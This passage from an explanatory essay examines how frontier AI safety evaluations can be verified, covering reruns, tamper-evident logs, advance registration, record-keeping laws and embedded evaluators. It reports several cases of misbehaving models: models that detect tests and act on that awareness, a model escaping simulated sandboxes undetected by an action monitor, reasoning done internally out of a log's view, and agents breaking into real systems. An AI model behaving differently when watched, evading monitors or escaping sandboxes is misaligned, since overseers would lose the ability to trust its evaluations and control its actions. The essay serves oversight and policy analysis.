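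A rerun can also reduce the damage from selective reporting. If an outside tester runs the danger test ten times and pools the results, readers have an estimate that the developer did not select, whatever happened to the missing logs. An estimate above the limit would not prove misconduct, because a single honest run can also fall below the limit by chance.

But the rerun has to use the same weights, tools and settings, and websites or software that the model used may have changed. When METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

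### A model that recognises the test

Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

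Anthropic tried to measure how often a model acts on the suspicion that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43 percent of the automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, the judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, since a model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that attacks a target because it believes the target is simulated may look less safe than it is.

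Drug testing has nothing comparable to a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the Barr arithmetic, repetition was useless when every retest shared the same error, and awareness of the test could have the same effect here. The developer could keep every log, report every run and still publish a misleading result. To find out, a reviewer would have to go beyond inspecting records and run an experiment that varies how realistic the test is and compares the model's behaviour. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report on overseeing AI systems, and they disagreed over whether staged tests of misbehaviour provide any meaningful evidence, according to its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

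The transcripts may also become less informative. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For earlier models the figure was about six minutes. A log contains what a model wrote, so a reviewer learns less about how the model reached an answer if it did the work internally.

In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Action logs are therefore still useful, but a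 review that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Tamper-evident logs and advance registration

Cryptography can make secret edits to a log detectable. A program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside organisation each day, the developer cannot rebuild the chain without being detected.

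The method is old and fast. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged the fingerprints in a tree so that a reviewer does not have to read the whole chain. They tested it on 80 million entries from ordinary computer logs. Their system needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a given entry was in the log, where a simple chain might need 800 megabytes, and it handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. An evaluation team that produces a few thousand logs a day would hardly notice the extra computation.

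In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used a cryptographic proof to show that a model with fixed, secret weights had achieved a stated result on public test data. They demonstrated the method on several real models, and the computing it needed varied by model. It would guard against a developer testing one version and releasing another.

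Neither technique prevents selective reporting by itself. A developer could run the danger test five times and enter only the lowest score in a tamper-evident log. To prevent this, the outside organisation has to know about each run before it starts. If the scheduler blocks a safety test until the developer has registered the model version, tasks, settings and planned number of runs, a registration with no result shows up as a gap, like a missing page in a numbered notebook.

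Medical researchers have tried registering a clinical trial's main outcome in advance. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, when registration was required, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in research over those decades may explain some of the drop, but it is large enough to suggest that researchers had previously been choosing among outcomes.

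Someone still has to compare the results with the registered plan. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals, they found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter to the journal. An AI registry that nobody read would probably work no better than Able's audit trail.

Registering every exploratory prompt individually would be a nuisance and achieve little. A sensible registration rule would let developers register exploratory prompts in bulk, by stating the tasks and the period, and require full details only for the final runs.

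### What the law requires developers to keep

Part 211 makes drug manufacturers keep complete test data for at least a year after a batch expires, and FDA investigators can read and copy the data at the plant. The main AI laws are about documents that summarise tests.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers keep every run? | No, but they must document their evaluations and results | No | No |
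| For how long must they keep records? | At least 10 years after release, under the Code | Five years, for material redacted from published documents | Five years, for redacted material |
| Who may see more than the public? | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries of some risks | A new state office, which receives disclosures and incident reports |

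The European powers are the broadest. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and document their methods and results. The Commission can demand this documentation. If it is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

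The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, although most leading developers have signed it. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Sampling transcripts is a good idea, but five is a small number. If 2 of the 50 transcripts in the danger test revealed a serious fault, a random sample of five would miss both 81 percent of the time. The developer also chooses which runs to report and draws the sample from them.

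The Commission could ask for more logs, but a developer cannot hand over a file it has lawfully deleted. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real systems. If they are right, the Commission may find it hardest to demand logs of the runs that matter most for safety.

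The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains. By default, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If a developer left four runs out of its assessment, it would have nothing about those runs to redact, so the five-year rule would not require it to keep records of them.

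The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reporting the lowest of five scores as if it were the only one might violate this, unless the statement was made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state would first have to learn about the other four scores, which may depend on an employee reporting them, just as the FDA learned about Able from insiders. According to Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, the statute protects employees who report serious risks or violations to the state's attorney general or federal authorities.

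New York came closer to a rule like the FDA's but then dropped it. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It would also have required an annual independent audit and given the state access to unredacted safety protocols, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. After negotiations with the governor, the final law lost the audit requirement but kept a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

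What remains of the New York law largely follows California's. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that only use or build on other firms' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law therefore probably doesn't cover most specialist testing companies, including firms like the one that built the misconfigured tests for Anthropic. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so more detailed record-keeping rules could follow.

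None of these laws makes deleting the log of an unreported test an offence by itself. Fresenius paid $50 million in a case about withholding records from investigators who had a clear right to see them. An AI developer in California or New York that deleted the logs of four unfavourable runs before anyone asked for them would not obviously have broken any record-keeping rule.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

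Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where the runs take place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei first promised such evaluators in September, with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

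Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its own risk assessments. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. In a separate partnership, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture are each supposed to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

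The idea's advantage over reviewing finished logs is that someone who is in the building when a team runs the danger test five times does not have to reconstruct four missing runs from a compute bill. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, whereas some of the worst problems, including the Hugging Face break-in, arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from the idea because it tests models commercially and has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

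The main objection is that the evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that the company can revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw.

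The staffing comparison with the FDA is more favourable to METR than SE Gyges suggests. Four investigators spent 29 days at Able, or at most 116 working days between them, while six full-time evaluators would have about 1,500 in a year. But the evaluators have far more to read, and they must also judge whether the tests are any good, which the FDA could largely assume.

The objection about independence is harder to answer. Anthropic can require the METR team to redact some sensitive findings, and for the October review it could also veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a veto limits a reviewer's independence even if the company rarely uses it. Ranbaxy also paid for its outside expert, but a court order ensured that the FDA received each report at the same time as the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)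 acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

A law could fix some of this by making access permanent and sending reports to a regulator, so SE Gyges's criticism applies more to Anthropic's voluntary arrangement than to legislation. Others distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside the company. According to Axios, the presidential adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture".

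Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details, particularly any rule that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. It is a weaker objection to embedded evaluators themselves, since they would have access to Anthropic's unreported runs as well as its competitors'. Finding those runs would depend on terms that Anthropic has left open, including whether evaluators may search the compute records without asking first and report a missing log outside the company.
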